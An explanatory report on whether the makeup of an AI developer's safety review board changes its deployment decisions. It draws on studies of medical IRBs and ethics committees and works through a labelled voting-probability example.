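# Does who sits on an AI lab's safety review board change its decisions?

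## What review boards are and how they decide

Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable AI models, have internal committees that review a model before the company trains it further, lets staff use it or releases it. These committees have different names and powers. Here, "safety body" means any of them.

Suppose tests show that a company's new model gives more help with cyberattacks than its last one did, but that the safeguards block most of the misuse testers attempted. A review board has to decide whether that is good enough. A board of seven engineers might say yes. If a lawyer and an outside security researcher replaced two of the engineers, the board might say no, or yes with conditions. The two boards might also agree every time, because the evidence settles the matter or because new members go along with everybody else. A developer has good reason to want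 to know whether membership changes decisions, because if it does, choosing the members is a serious safety decision, and if it doesn't, the company would do better to work on something else, such as how the board counts votes or its power to stop a launch.

AI companies publish little about what happens in these meetings, but researchers have studied two kinds of committee that medicine has used for about fifty years. One kind, with mixed membership, decides whether scientists may carry out research on people. The other helps hospitals when treatment is disputed.

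### Institutional review boards

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that must approve research on people before it starts. The name is American, and equivalent committees elsewhere are often called "research ethics committees", but "IRB" can refer to them too.

The legal duty to have such boards goes back to a scandal described in *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began a study with the Tuskegee Institute to record how syphilis develops. It enrolled hundreds of African American men, some with the disease and some without. By 1943 penicillin was the standard treatment, but nobody offered it to the men with syphilis until 1972, when an Associated Press article made their mistreatment public. Two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which required any institution that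 wanted money for research on people from what is now the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) to set up a board to review that research.

The Act also created a national commission, whose 1979 Belmont Report set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence (protect people from harm and maximize the benefits) and justice (share the burdens and benefits of research fairly). HHS based its regulations largely on that report, and in 1991 fourteen other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of them, which is known as the Common Rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own very similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices.

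GAO counted about 2,300 boards in the United States, run by about 1,800 organizations. Most belong to universities. Independent boards, which have no tie to any organization that conducts or sponsors research, reviewed 48 percent of the research on certain investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012. By the time of GAO's audit, neither of the two federal oversight agencies had assessed how well the boards protect people, partly because nobody had a validated way to measure it.

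### Who has to be on the board

US law requires only limited variety among a review board's members. Under *IRB membership*, section 46.107 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), a board needs at least five members with varying backgrounds. They must include at least one person with mainly scientific concerns, at least one with mainly nonscientific concerns (a non-scientist member), and at least one with no other affiliation with the institution and no immediate relative affiliated with it (an unaffiliated member). "Lay member" is a looser label for a non-scientist, an unaffiliated member, or someone who is both.

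The rule allows one person to fill both roles. Four of a university's scientists and a retired local minister could form a lawful board if together they knew enough about the relevant law and professional standards. Several other countries reserve a larger share of seats for lay members.

The remaining requirements are less strict, except the one on conflicts of interest. The institution has to pay attention to diversity of race, gender and culture. If the board often reviews research on children, prisoners or other people who are easy to pressure, the institution has to consider adding someone who knows that group well, but it doesn't have to add one. A member with a conflicting interest in a project may answer the board's questions about it but may not otherwise take part in the review. Some universities go further. At the University of Nevada, Reno, *IRB Committee Membership* bars anyone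 responsible for business development from the board and requires a member who represents the perspective of research participants.

It is hard to say who counts as a non-scientist because the two federal agencies use almost the same words in their regulations but interpret them differently. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees IRBs, asks whether a person's training, background and occupation would incline them to view research from outside any biomedical or behavioral discipline. The FDA wants someone with little or no scientific or medical training, which rules out nurses and pharmacists. It also tells boards not to rely on someone with both a law degree and a nursing qualification as their non-scientist.

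In 2011, SACHRP, a committee that advises the HHS secretary, reviewed the disagreement in its *Recommendation on IRB Membership and Definition of Non-scientist* and asked the agencies for joint guidance that left some room for judgment. It thought that a long-serving elementary school teacher with earlier training in psychology could reasonably sit as a non-scientist, and that a lawyer who specialized in biomedical patents could sit as a scientist. SACHRP wanted the non-scientist seat to ensure that at least one member does not identify with the researchers. That seems a better test than a degree, but it is much harder to check from a list of members. Comparisons of boards by their number of "non-scientists" may therefore treat quite different people as equivalent.

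### From application to verdict

A review begins when a researcher sends the board a protocol, meaning a detailed plan of the study, along with the consent form and any recruitment material. If the study falls into certain listed categories and poses no more than minimal risk (roughly, no more than people meet in daily life or in a routine medical examination), the chair or another experienced member can review it alone. In this process, called expedited review, the lone reviewer can approve the study or ask for changes, but only the board can refuse it, at a meeting.

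Boards review riskier studies at a meeting. Many boards first assign each study to one or more members, the primary reviewers, who read it closely. The checklist in FDA's *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Written Procedures* (2018) suggests that each board write down how its reviewer system works, and which documents go to all members and which only to some. At Mid Michigan College, for example, primary reviewers are assigned studies by expertise and lead the discussion. The other members review only a summary, though they can ask for the full file. On a board like this, most voting members know the study mainly through a colleague's account of it.

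The members then check the study against a fixed list of criteria. The researcher must have kept the risks to participants as low as sound design allows, and those risks must be reasonable given the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. The choice of participants must be fair, and participants must give informed consent. The researcher must also plan to protect their privacy and monitor their safety where appropriate. People vulnerable to pressure need extra safeguards. Members should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge, such as effects on public policy, among the risks of the research.

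At the end of the discussion, the board gives a formal verdict. Under the regulations, it can approve a study, require modifications or disapprove it. In guidance from 2010, HHS divides the option of requiring modifications in two, making four possible verdicts.

| Verdict | What the board has concluded | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | The study meets every criterion as it stands | The research may begin, if the institution also agrees |
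| Approve with conditions | The study will meet every criterion once the researcher makes specific changes or confirms specific points | The chair or another qualified person checks the response, with no need for a second meeting |
| Defer | The board cannot yet tell whether the study meets the criteria | The researcher revises the plan or supplies information, and the board reviews it again at a later meeting |
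| Refuse | The board cannot find that the study meets the criteria, and rejects it | The board gives written reasons, and the researcher may respond |

Researchers often confuse the two middle verdicts, "deferred" and "modifications to secure approval", and the University of Rochester's *Deferred vs. Modifications to Secure Approval* explains the difference, which depends on whether the board can specify the change it needs. Suppose a study carries a risk of bleeding, and board members are worried because the protocol doesn't mention participants who have recently taken aspirin. If the board asks the researcher whether the study will exclude anyone who has taken aspirin in the past 14 days, it generally has to defer, because it needs the answer to judge the risk. If it decides that the study is acceptable provided those people are excluded, it can approve the study on that condition the same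 day. A board with a member who knows enough to write the condition can therefore save the researcher a second meeting.

### Quorum and majority

A full board can vote on a study only if more than half of its members are present, including at least one non-scientist. To be approved, the study then needs the votes of more than half of the members present. HHS's *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) gives both requirements in section 46.108.

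On a board of seven, four members make a quorum. Approval takes three votes if four or five members attend and four votes if six or seven attend, so three members, fewer than half the board, can approve a study. If the board has only one non-scientist and that person is absent, the other six cannot vote on the study, even if they all agree.

An abstention has the same effect as a vote against, because the member who abstains is still present. With all seven members present, three votes in favor, one against and three abstentions leave the study one vote short of approval. FDA's *Minutes of Institutional Review Board (IRB) Meetings* (2017), joint guidance with OHRP, does not count a member who withdraws over a conflict of interest toward the quorum. If only four members are present and one withdraws, the board therefore cannot vote on that study unless an alternate steps in.

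The unaffiliated member does not have to be present for a vote. So a university could fill the non-scientist seat with its own lawyer, meet while the unaffiliated member is away, and approve a study with no outsider present. Absent members may send opinions for those present to consider, but the FDA does not let boards count these opinions as votes. An absent member also cannot send a colleague to vote instead. Outside experts may advise the board but cannot vote.

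When members disagree, they can keep talking, ask the researcher for clarification or settle the issue by a vote. The minutes must summarize the dispute and give the number of votes for, against and abstaining, but they need not say how each member voted. This makes it harder to study whether membership affects decisions, since the minutes may show a vote of 12 to 1 without identifying the dissenter.

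An institution's officials can block a study that its IRB has approved, but HHS rules do not allow them to approve one that the IRB has not approved.

### Clinical ethics committees

A clinical ethics committee is a hospital committee that advises on ethical disputes about patient care and occasionally decides them. A typical case starts when a doctor and a patient's family cannot agree about an important treatment. Saint Joseph's University's *Hospital Ethics Committees* describes a process in which one or more members trained in bioethics evaluate the case, then present their findings to the rest of the committee. Many committees also help write hospital policy and teach staff about ethics.

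Clinical ethics committees differ from IRBs mainly in having less power. The American Medical Association (2022) wants their members to serve as "advisors and educators rather than decision makers". It says patients, doctors and administrators should all be free to reject a recommendation, though doctors and other staff who do so should explain their reasoning. A researcher who disregarded an IRB's refusal, by contrast, would be breaking the rules. So a new member of a clinical ethics committee could completely change its advice without affecting what happens to the patient.

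The committees started out with more than an advisory role. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that Karen Quinlan's guardian could have her respirator disconnected if her doctor consulted a hospital ethics committee. According to *Institutional ethics committee and case consultation*, the committee first had to agree with the doctor's prognosis, which in effect gave it a veto on a medical question rather than an ethical one. Ethics committees spread quickly through hospitals of all sizes after a 1991 law and a 1992 requirement from the body that accredited US hospitals.

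### Deployment reviews at AI developers

A deployment review is an AI developer's examination of a model's risks and safeguards before the model is put to use inside or outside the company. The safety body that carries it out works much like an IRB. Its members review a plan before it goes ahead, relying heavily on documents written by the people who want to proceed. They weigh possible harm against expected benefit and ask whether the safeguards reduce the harm enough. Like an IRB, they can approve the plan, approve it with conditions such as closer monitoring or a smaller first group of users, postpone the decision until more tests are done, or refuse. The two bodies are less alike in law and scope. A US university must by law keep a non-scientist on its IRB, while an AI developer largely writes its own rules on who sits on the safety body, how they vote and whether an executive can overrule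 them. Many of the people a released model could harm also never agreed to take part in anything, so a deployment review has to consider the sort of wider effects that IRB members are supposed to leave aside.

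## What it means for a member to change a decision

A member changed a board's decision if the same board, reviewing the same case under the same rules, would have decided differently with another person in that seat. Any claim that a member changed a decision is therefore partly about a meeting that never took place. A member can say a great deal at the actual meeting without changing the decision in this sense.

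"Outcome" has to cover the conditions as well as the verdict. Two safety bodies make different decisions if one approves a model for general release and the other approves it on condition that only a few hundred vetted customers use it for the first two months.

Whether a member changes a decision also depends on who would otherwise have held the seat. An outside security researcher may change a decision compared with an engineer from the company's product team, but not compared with one from its security team. The comparison has to keep everything else about the board the same. A company that brings in an outsider may also enlarge the board, rewrite its voting rule or give it new powers, and a simple before-and-after comparison would include the effects of those changes in the newcomer's apparent effect.

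Researchers can't be certain whether a member changed a particular decision, because they can't rerun the meeting without that member. At best, they can estimate how much a certain kind of member raises or lowers the chance of an outcome over many cases.

### Four routes to a different outcome

A member can change an outcome by casting the decisive vote, by persuading other members, or by raising a fact or proposing a condition that nobody else would have. A member can also change it before the meeting, if applicants who expect that person to object alter their proposals or never submit them.

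A member can change a decision without casting the deciding vote, and the vote count may not show that influence. For example, a safety body might approve a release by seven votes to none, with one condition. One member may have thought of the condition, or talked three colleagues out of refusing. Or the company may have removed the model's riskiest feature a month earlier because it expected her to object. The minutes could be identical in all these cases, and also if she had no influence.

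Decisive votes seem to be rare on IRBs because members rarely split. At a teaching hospital that Chlebowski studied in 1984, the board was unanimous in 97 percent of cases. Laura Stark, a sociologist who observed and recorded the meetings of three boards for her book *Behind Closed Doors*, saw no dissent stronger than an abstention. Some boards don't hold formal votes. Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum surveyed boards at 61 US institutions in the mid-1970s, and only half took them, according to the summary in National Academies Press' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*.

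If a board decides by majority and everyone votes yes, normally no single member is pivotal, because the study would have passed without that member's vote. If the board requires unanimity, every member who votes yes is pivotal, since any of them could have stopped the study. A quarter of the boards in the 1970s survey required unanimity.

Stark thinks that members have most of their influence in the discussion, before any vote. She told Inside Higher Ed that members tend to "arrive at meetings with disagreements and leave with genuine consensus", and that the big question is whom the others accept as the expert. If she is right, membership could matter a great deal even on a board that never records a dissenting vote. Her evidence comes from sitting in on meetings, and the minutes alone would not show whether a member was persuaded or got tired of arguing.

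Tracing a fact or a condition back to a person is just as hard, though Chlebowski's study contains a hint. The hospital's board deferred 13 new studies in a year, partly because lay members worried about whether the plans protected participants well enough. Without the lay members, the board might have approved those studies without deferring them, or a doctor on the board might have raised the same worry.

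Applicants' behavior before the meeting leaves even less of a record. Coleman and Bouësseau (2008), in *How do we know that research ethics committees are really working?*, argue that merely having to ask for approval should weed out the most egregious proposals. Rice, in *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research*, argues that scientists use animals to avoid the IRB even when they believe they should be studying people. Both are effects of having a board, and they count as effects of membership only if applicants would have behaved differently with someone else on it.

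A board does seem able to change a study before reviewing it, because applicants can find out what that board worries about and adjust their plans. Before Stark submitted her own project to the boards at Princeton and the National Institutes of Health, their administrators told her which concerns each board would and wouldn't have. In Rubenstein's *5 Questions With . . . Laura Stark on Human-Subject Regulations* (2012), she advises other researchers to interpret the rules conservatively and propose safeguards they find workable, so that the board doesn't impose its own.

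### What one vote is worth

An example with invented numbers can show how much a single vote might matter. A seven-member safety board is voting on a release that it ought to block, and blocking it takes four votes. Each insider (an employee of the company) votes to block with probability 0.2, and each outsider with probability 0.6. The members vote independently.

With seven insiders, the chance that at least four vote to block a dangerous release is 3.3 percent. Replacing one of them with an outsider doubles that chance to 6.6 percent, but the board still lets the release through more than nine times out of ten.

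To see where the gain comes from, look at the other six members, all insiders. If four or more of them vote to block, the release is blocked whoever has the seventh seat. If two or fewer do, it goes ahead whoever has the seventh seat. The seventh member is pivotal only if exactly three of the six vote to block. For any particular three, the chance that they vote to block and the rest don't is 0.2³ × 0.8³, or about 0.0041. There are 20 ways to pick three people out of six, so the chance of a three-three split is about 0.082. The gain is then:

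(0.6 − 0.2) × 0.082 ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 percentage points

Replacing one member changes the chance of blocking by the difference between the two people's chances of voting to block, multiplied by the chance that the other members are exactly one vote short of blocking. This pivotal-member formula also works for other board sizes and thresholds, but the results change a good deal if there are several outsiders or a different voting rule.

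The second factor limits how much any newcomer can change by voting. An outsider who was certain to vote against the release would raise the chance of blocking it only to 9.9 percent, because the other six would usually outvote her. The seventh member's vote matters much more in close cases, and hardly at all when the insiders all find a case easy. If each of the six insiders had a 50 percent chance of voting to block, they would split three-three 31 percent of the time, and the original outsider would add 12.5 percentage points to the chance of blocking instead of 3.3.

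A member can change a decision without improving it. An outsider who is readier to block dangerous releases may also be readier to block harmless ones, and the formula also gives the increase in harmless releases blocked.

### What the independence assumption hides

Real board members read the same test results, often written by the same team, and many have similar training, so they tend to vote the same way. Suppose that in one dangerous release out of five the evidence is so plain that every insider votes to block, and that in the other four every insider misses the problem. Each insider still votes to block with probability 0.2, but a board of seven insiders blocks 20 percent of dangerous releases, instead of the 3.3 percent it would block if members voted independently. Replacing one insider with an outsider changes no decisions, because the other six never split three-three.

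Assuming that members vote independently also rules out persuasion, which can change a decision far more than a member's own vote. Suppose an outsider's arguments raise each insider's chance of voting to block from 0.2 to 0.3, and the members otherwise vote independently as before.

| Example board | Chance of blocking the release |
|---|---|
| Seven insiders | 3.3% |
| Six insiders and an outsider who votes but persuades nobody | 6.6% |
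| Seven insiders and an outside adviser who persuades but has no vote | 12.6% |
| Six insiders and an outsider who votes and persuades | 18.2% |

In this example, an adviser without a vote makes more difference than a silent member with one, even though she moves each insider only slightly. This result depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows for real boards. But a company that appoints an outsider and gives her no time to speak, or no access to the test results, may lose most of what she could contribute.

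### Why approval rates are a blunt measure

IRBs almost never reject proposals, so comparing rejection rates between boards can hardly show whether membership has an effect. The figures below come from three studies summarized by National Academies Press: the 1970s survey, Chlebowski's study of the teaching hospital, and a 1987 survey in which Cleary asked the heads of political science departments what had happened to their researchers' proposals.

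| Proposals | Approved as submitted | Changed, commented on or deferred | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61 US institutions, 1974–75 | 44% | 50% | Not given separately |
| One teaching hospital, 168 new studies in a year | 28% | 72% | 0 |
| Political science departments, 181 proposals | 88% | 12% | 0 |

Boards may once have intervened even less. In a 1969 survey of 300 biomedical boards, Barber and colleagues found that 34 percent had never changed or rejected a project. Stark estimated more recently, in the interview with Rubenstein, that boards approve studies with modifications about 95 percent of the time, and that both refusals and clean approvals are rare. One reason refusals are rare may be that plainly unethical studies are now, according to *Institutional Review Board Assessment*, "few and far between".

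When refusals are this rare, even a large effect of membership would be hard to detect. Suppose a new kind of member doubled a board's refusal rate from 1 to 2 percent. To have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the 5 percent significance level, a researcher would need about 2,300 proposals reviewed with that member and 2,300 without. Chlebowski's hospital would have taken almost 14 years to review enough proposals for either group.

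The approval rate can also stay the same while the decisions change. A new member might get a board to stop two bad studies it would have approved and to approve two good ones it would have stopped. A board may also stop a study without refusing it. Of the 13 studies that the hospital board deferred, researchers dropped four and won approval for the other nine after revising them.

People who agree on the approval rate can still disagree about what it means. Hansen, Goodman and Chandna (2012), in *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions*, suspect that US committees on animal research approve nearly everything because animal researchers dominate them. Two of the three worked for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals. But, as Varga (2013) reports in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*,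 others have pointed out that there is no standard for how many proposals a committee should reject. A 98 percent approval rate could come from a committee captured by researchers, or from applicants who have learned what the committee wants. Hansen and colleagues left it to later researchers to test whether a committee's membership is correlated with its decisions.

Modification rates are more useful than refusal rates because they vary more. In the 1970s survey, 14 percent of boards changed every study they reviewed, while 22 percent changed no more than a third. In Sweden, animal ethics committees approved most applications between 1989 and 2000, but 18.1 percent of those approvals came only after modifications, mostly to reduce harm to the animals. If a new member made a board more demanding, its modification rate would probably rise long before its refusal rate did.

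But a change is not necessarily an improvement, so counting only changes can make a board look more effective than it is. Lidz and colleagues documented 104 reviews at large medical institutions, and according to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the boards asked for changes to the consent form in 88 percent of them. In half of the reviews, they never compared the study's risks with its benefits. In the 1970s survey, boards often rewrote consent forms, but on average the new versions were no more readable or complete than the old ones.

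### When several boards judge the same case

Another weakness of comparing boards by their approval rates is that the boards review different studies. Several researchers avoided this problem by giving the same case to more than one board.

In 1982 Goldman and Katz sent the same three protocols to boards at 32 major US universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards took part. Each protocol had serious ethical problems, flaws in its scientific design and an incomplete consent form. Most boards objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently identify the same deficiencies. A substantial number approved the flawed designs. The chair of one board protested that judging scientific design was not the board's job, so some of the disagreement may have been about what a board is for rather than how well its members spot problems.

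In *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) had 50 randomly chosen animal research committees each submit three protocols they had recently reviewed. A second committee then reviewed each protocol again. The two sets of approval decisions were statistically unrelated. When one committee disapproved a protocol, the other usually approved it.

Two details make this finding less damaging than it sounds. The second committees tended to be harsher, perhaps because the researchers weren't their colleagues. However, *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols*, a 2001 journal report on the study, adds that this did not fully explain the results. Hansen and colleagues also report that the original committees had approved 98 percent of their own protocols, so only about three of the 150 had not been approved, far too few to show whether committees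 agree on what to refuse.

The committees differed significantly on every aspect of the protocols that they rated except the expected pain to the animals, and Varga notes that pain was the aspect for which they had detailed criteria. This is what we would expect if Coleman and Bouësseau are right about IRBs. They argue that deciding whether a risk is reasonable takes a value judgment, and that without objective standards a committee relies on the values of its current members. If so, membership should matter more where the rules use words like "reasonable" than where they are specific. But detailed criteria would also reduce disagreements unrelated to values, such as those over what the question meant.

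English committees disagree too, even though they all work under one national authority with shared procedures and templates. *Measuring inconsistency in research ethics committee review* (Trace and Kolstoe, 2017) analyzed three exercises in which several committees reviewed the same study. Six of 15 committees rejected a trial of Chinese herbal medicine for urinary infections, and the rest gave provisional opinions. Five of 20 rejected a study of sleeping boxes for newborns. In these two exercises the committees couldn't question the researchers, so some may have rejected a study over problems that a short conversation would have resolved. The minutes of the herbal medicine reviews also didn't show clearly why some committees rejected the trial while others only asked for changes.

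The third exercise was closer to a normal review, because the committees didn't know they were being compared and most spoke to a researcher. They reviewed a trial of two ways of managing blood transfusions in premature babies, which enrolled babies by default unless their parents opted out. Nine of the 12 committees eventually approved it. The other three refused, and all three considered opt-out consent ethically invalid. The committees had the same facts but disagreed on a principle, so a different member might well have changed a committee's decision. Trace and Kolstoe did not compare the committees' members, so nobody knows whether the members of the three that refused had anything in common.

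GenOSept, an international study of the genetics of sepsis, recorded who sat on the ethics committees that reviewed it. Its organizers submitted a common protocol in 18 countries. *Methodological challenges in European ethics approvals for a genetic epidemiology study* (Tridente, Holloway and colleagues, 2019) reports that committees in 14 countries approved the study at every participating hospital. Some local committees in Germany, Italy and Israel refused, and the study couldn't go ahead at all in Portugal. The committees in Croatia, Greece, Hungary and Poland were made up entirely of doctors, while those in the other 14 countries usually included lay members.

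All four countries with lasting refusals had lay members on their committees, and all four countries with doctors-only committees eventually approved the study. This could be chance, since four countries picked at random from the 18 would all have lay members about a third of the time. Hungary also doesn't fit the pattern well. Its doctors-only committee first rejected the study and approved it only after an appeal and two years of correspondence, when it was too late to recruit any hospitals.

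The countries also had different laws. Austrian law required patients to consent in person, so the study there had to exclude anyone too ill to do so, whatever the committee members thought. National law can't explain why the study won approval for 14 Italian intensive care units but not for eight others. But the Italian committees may have differed in procedures, workload or past experience as well as in their members.

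Same-case studies therefore establish that it matters which board reviews a proposal, but not that it matters who sits on the board. To establish that, a researcher would also need to know how often a board with the same members would contradict itself. Coleman and Bouësseau warn that a single committee may handle similar issues inconsistently from one meeting to the next. If that happens often, some of the disagreement between boards is noise that no choice of members would remove.

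### Precedent as a rival explanation

Stark attributes the differences between boards to their past decisions rather than their current members. When she gave 18 boards a hypothetical study of whether employers screen former convicts by race, their responses were very different. In her view, members understand a new proposal by comparing it with cases their board has handled before, and every board has handled different ones. A board that once had trouble with a study of this type will be strict with the next, even if the people who remember the trouble have left.

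This would explain how boards can differ from one another and still be fairly consistent over time. It also implies that replacing one member would change little, at least at first, because the newcomer would learn how the board does things. To strengthen this effect, *Clarifying how to deploy the public interest criterion in consent waivers* recommends that institutions compile summaries of past judgments so that turnover does not substantially affect outcomes. That recommendation makes sense only if turnover sometimes does affect them.

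Membership can still matter when a board follows precedent, because somebody was on the board when it decided the first case of each kind. If later members follow that decision, the people who made it have changed many outcomes, including some after they left. Comparing boards by their current members would miss this influence. Members would also have the most influence on a new board, or on an old board facing a new kind of case. Most cases that come before an AI developer's safety body are of a new kind.

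If a board's decisions depend on its current members rather than on precedent, its verdicts on similar cases should shift when its members change instead of staying much the same. Testing this would take years of records from the same boards, which hardly anyone has collected.

### What researchers have not measured

*A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies that evaluated research ethics review. Forty-five of them analyzed the composition of boards. Only two used data collected over time. One followed what became of approved projects, and the other tracked applications, approvals and requested modifications, but neither looked at what happened when members changed. None of the 198 was a controlled trial of any part of the review process, randomized or not.

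A decade later the gap was still there. In *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research on Research Ethics Board Membership*, Tumilty, Young and colleagues (2025) looked for research on members and their expertise, and found 38 studies from a search in 2022. Nineteen were surveys, 13 were interview studies, and most of the rest were case studies that combined such methods with documents. These methods can show who sits on boards and what members think of their own influence, but not what a board would have decided without a particular member, which the member doesn't know either.

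Tumilty and colleagues list the shortage of studies on how membership affects decisions among their major findings. Yet they write in their introduction that members' identity and expertise influence decisions and that composition plays a key role. Most people in the field believe this, and it may well be true, but the evidence Tumilty and colleagues collected doesn't justify that much confidence.

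Part of the difficulty is that nobody has agreed on what a good decision is. A researcher can show that a new member made a board stricter without knowing whether the board now protects people better. This problem led GAO in 2023 to call for federal agencies to examine ways to measure how effective IRBs are. Its suggestions included surveys of research participants, audits of meetings by members of other boards, and mock protocols.

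Mock protocols are the most promising way to test whether membership matters. A researcher could write a proposal with known flaws, give it to many pairs of boards that differ by one member, and count how many flaws each board catches. GAO has already shown that the basic method works. In an undercover investigation reported in 2009, it submitted a protocol for a fictitious medical device to three independent boards, and one of them, which later closed, approved it.

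HHS agreed with the 2023 recommendation, took advice from SACHRP, and held a public meeting in October 2024 where experts discussed four approaches to measurement. It has not adopted any new approaches. GAO has still marked the recommendation as implemented, because it had asked the agencies to examine the options and use them "as appropriate".

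## Members' professions, expertise and values

Besides running experiments with mock protocols, researchers can study whether a member's background matters in two ways. They can survey board members and compare the answers by profession, though this records only the members' opinions. They can also study courts, some of which assign judges or jurors to cases more or less at random. These studies cover real decisions, but judges and jurors do a rather different job from board members.

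### Four meanings of "background"

People who want a board with varied members may mean variety in any of four things. Technical expertise is knowledge of the subject, such as whether a dose is dangerous or whether an attacker could get around a safeguard. Professional training is broader and includes the habits people pick up in a job, such as which problems they look for first and whose word they trust. Demographic identity includes sex, race and age. Personal values include how much risk to one person someone would accept to benefit others.

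Members' professions, expertise and values often go together, but they don't have to. A university might give a retired chemist the seat it reserves for the public's representative. Even if she has never worked for the university and hasn't been in a laboratory for ten years, she still has a chemist's training and expertise, and she may be as keen on research as anyone on the faculty. A bus driver of the same age, sex and race might have nothing else in common with her. If the bus driver had a child with an incurable disease, she might be more willing than the chemist to approve a risky trial.

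*Health Research Ethics Committees in South Africa 12 years into democracy* (Moodley and Myer, 2007) surveyed the country's 12 major health research committees. National guidelines defined a community representative as someone not involved in medical, legal or scientific work, preferably from the community. Ten committees had such members, among them a retired nurse, a retired headmaster, union members, students, and an ethicist and a theologian with doctorates. The committees could defend these choices under the guidelines, but a count of community representatives, like a count of non-scientists, would put the nurse and the union members in the same category.

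Expertise and values affect a board's decisions in different ways. An expert changes a decision mainly by supplying facts, which colleagues with quite different values can act on. A member with unusual values may know nothing that the others don't, so they have less reason to change their minds, and he has to rely more on his vote. A company could therefore get most of what an expert offers by inviting her to advise the board, but to get what the member with unusual values offers, it would have to give him a seat.

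A board may also want a mixed membership even if it would reach the same decisions without one. Moodley and Myer acknowledge the argument that a committee can protect participants without being diverse. They still think South Africa needs representative committees, because white-dominated institutions violated Black people's rights in the past and a committee of mostly white men could reinforce the power imbalance between researchers and participants.

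### What members think of risk and ethics

Rothstein and Phuong compared how nurses, physicians and unaffiliated members of IRBs rated the importance of various ethical issues. According to Relias Media's *Nurses can add ethical focus to IRB deliberations*, nurses were the only group that rated these issues as more important than the average member did. Physicians consistently rated them as less important than average. Unaffiliated members answered similarly to other groups, including administrators and pharmacists.

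US law reserves a seat for an unaffiliated member but not for a nurse. The survey suggests that nurses are more distinctive than unaffiliated members, at least in their stated attitudes. But it measured only opinions, and people who say ethics is important may not act accordingly. Both the nurses and the members as a whole rated nurses among the least influential people on the board. If they were right, nurses had little chance to act on their views, even though those views were the most distinctive of any group's.

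Rothstein proposes recruiting more members who aren't physicians and limiting the number who are. Larson, quoted in the same article, said that for a nurse alone among senior researchers, "it takes a lot of bravery to say something". She wants members who take the patient's side and also understand the biology, which combines particular values and expertise in one person. Such members would be harder to find than patient advocates or biologists, but also harder for colleagues to dismiss.

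Psychologists differ among themselves in a similar way. *The Institutional Review Board as a Mirror of Scientific and Ethical Standards* (Rosnow, Rotheram-Borus and colleagues, 1993) describes a survey in which Kimmel asked psychologists to judge the ethical costs and benefits of hypothetical studies. Those who put more weight on the costs were mainly women, had recently earned doctorates in counseling, school or community psychology, and worked in jobs that provide services. Those who put more weight on the benefits were mainly men who had held doctorates in a basic research field for longer and worked in research.

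It is hard to separate the effects of sex, seniority, field and employer in Kimmel's results. The nurses in Rothstein and Phuong's survey raise the same problem. They may care more about ethics because of their training, because they spend more time at the bedside, or because most nurses are women. A board that recruited a male nurse from a research unit might therefore not get the greater concern for ethics it expected. Rosnow and colleagues say only that the results "raise the suspicion" that a board's composition could influence its decisions. That caution seems right, because Kimmel's psychologists were giving opinions on hypothetical studies rather than deciding on real ones together.

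For *The Assessment of the risk/benefit ratio of phase II cancer clinical trials*, van Luijn, Keus and colleagues (2001) interviewed 53 IRB members from six Dutch research hospitals and cancer centers. Phase II trials give a new treatment to a fairly small number of patients to see whether it works well enough to study further. Side effects were the risk members mentioned most often, but about two-thirds also mentioned psychological and social risks or a worse quality of life. As benefits, 68 percent named psychological or social ones, and only 25 percent named the chance that the treatment would work.

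Between 15 and 34 percent of the members felt less than fully competent to judge aspects of a trial such as its originality, feasibility or methods. Non-physicians felt this more often. A member who doubts her own competence will probably defer to a colleague, so a board with varied members could still get its view of the science from two or three of them. Members rated themselves, so some of the physicians may have been more confident without being more competent.

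Few of the Dutch members weighed risks against benefits systematically. Most went by a general impression or preferred to leave the weighing to the board as a whole or to the patients. If every member leaves it to the board, the weighing doesn't get done. *Evaluating the Risks and Benefits*, which also draws on interviews with 53 Dutch members, probably the same ones, reports that members often complained they had no criteria for judging the balance, which partly explains the difficulty. Coleman and Bouësseau argue that a committee without objective standards falls back on its members' values, and this should apply to boards like these.

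The members may still agree about a given study. In a follow-up by the same research group, 43 Dutch review board members judged one breast cancer trial by questionnaire. *The assessment of the risk-benefit ratio of phase II cancer clinical trials* (Musschenga and colleagues, 2006) reports that most of them expected the patients to suffer serious inconvenience and fairly severe, sometimes life-threatening side effects, with only a modest likelihood of benefit. Most also considered the study important, thought the balance of risks and benefits favorable and believed that a board should approve it. Given that majority, replacing one of these members with another would nearly always have left a board's verdict unchanged.

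Members who rated the balance of risks and benefits more favorably were also more likely to find the trial ethically acceptable. They may have weighed the risks first and then judged the trial, but it could equally be that members who liked the trial judged its risks more leniently. Only an experiment that varied the risks and held everything else constant could distinguish these explanations.

AEA RCT Registry's *Balancing Risk and Rewards* describes a plan to send about 900 people three hypothetical protocols each, with the protocols' characteristics varied at random. A University of Chicago board approved the experiment in 2021. This kind of design lets researchers measure how much each feature of a study sways an individual and, if they also know each person's profession, whether physicians and nurses react differently. Because people answer alone, it can't show whether a nurse would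 persuade the physicians.

Outsiders may not always be stricter than insiders. Wendler and colleagues surveyed IRB members and the US public about phase I cancer trials in children, the earliest tests of a drug in such patients. According to Relias Media's *Parents, IRBs Hold Different Views on Phase I Pediatric Oncology Trials*, IRB members were more likely than the public to think that the risks outweigh the potential medical benefits. Parents think about what it would be like to care for a child with severe cancer and no other treatment. A board that gave a seat to someone with typical public views might approve more of these trials. In the earlier worked example, the outsider was three times as likely as an insider to vote to block a release, but nobody knows whether the real difference is that large, or even whether outsiders are more likely to block a release at all.

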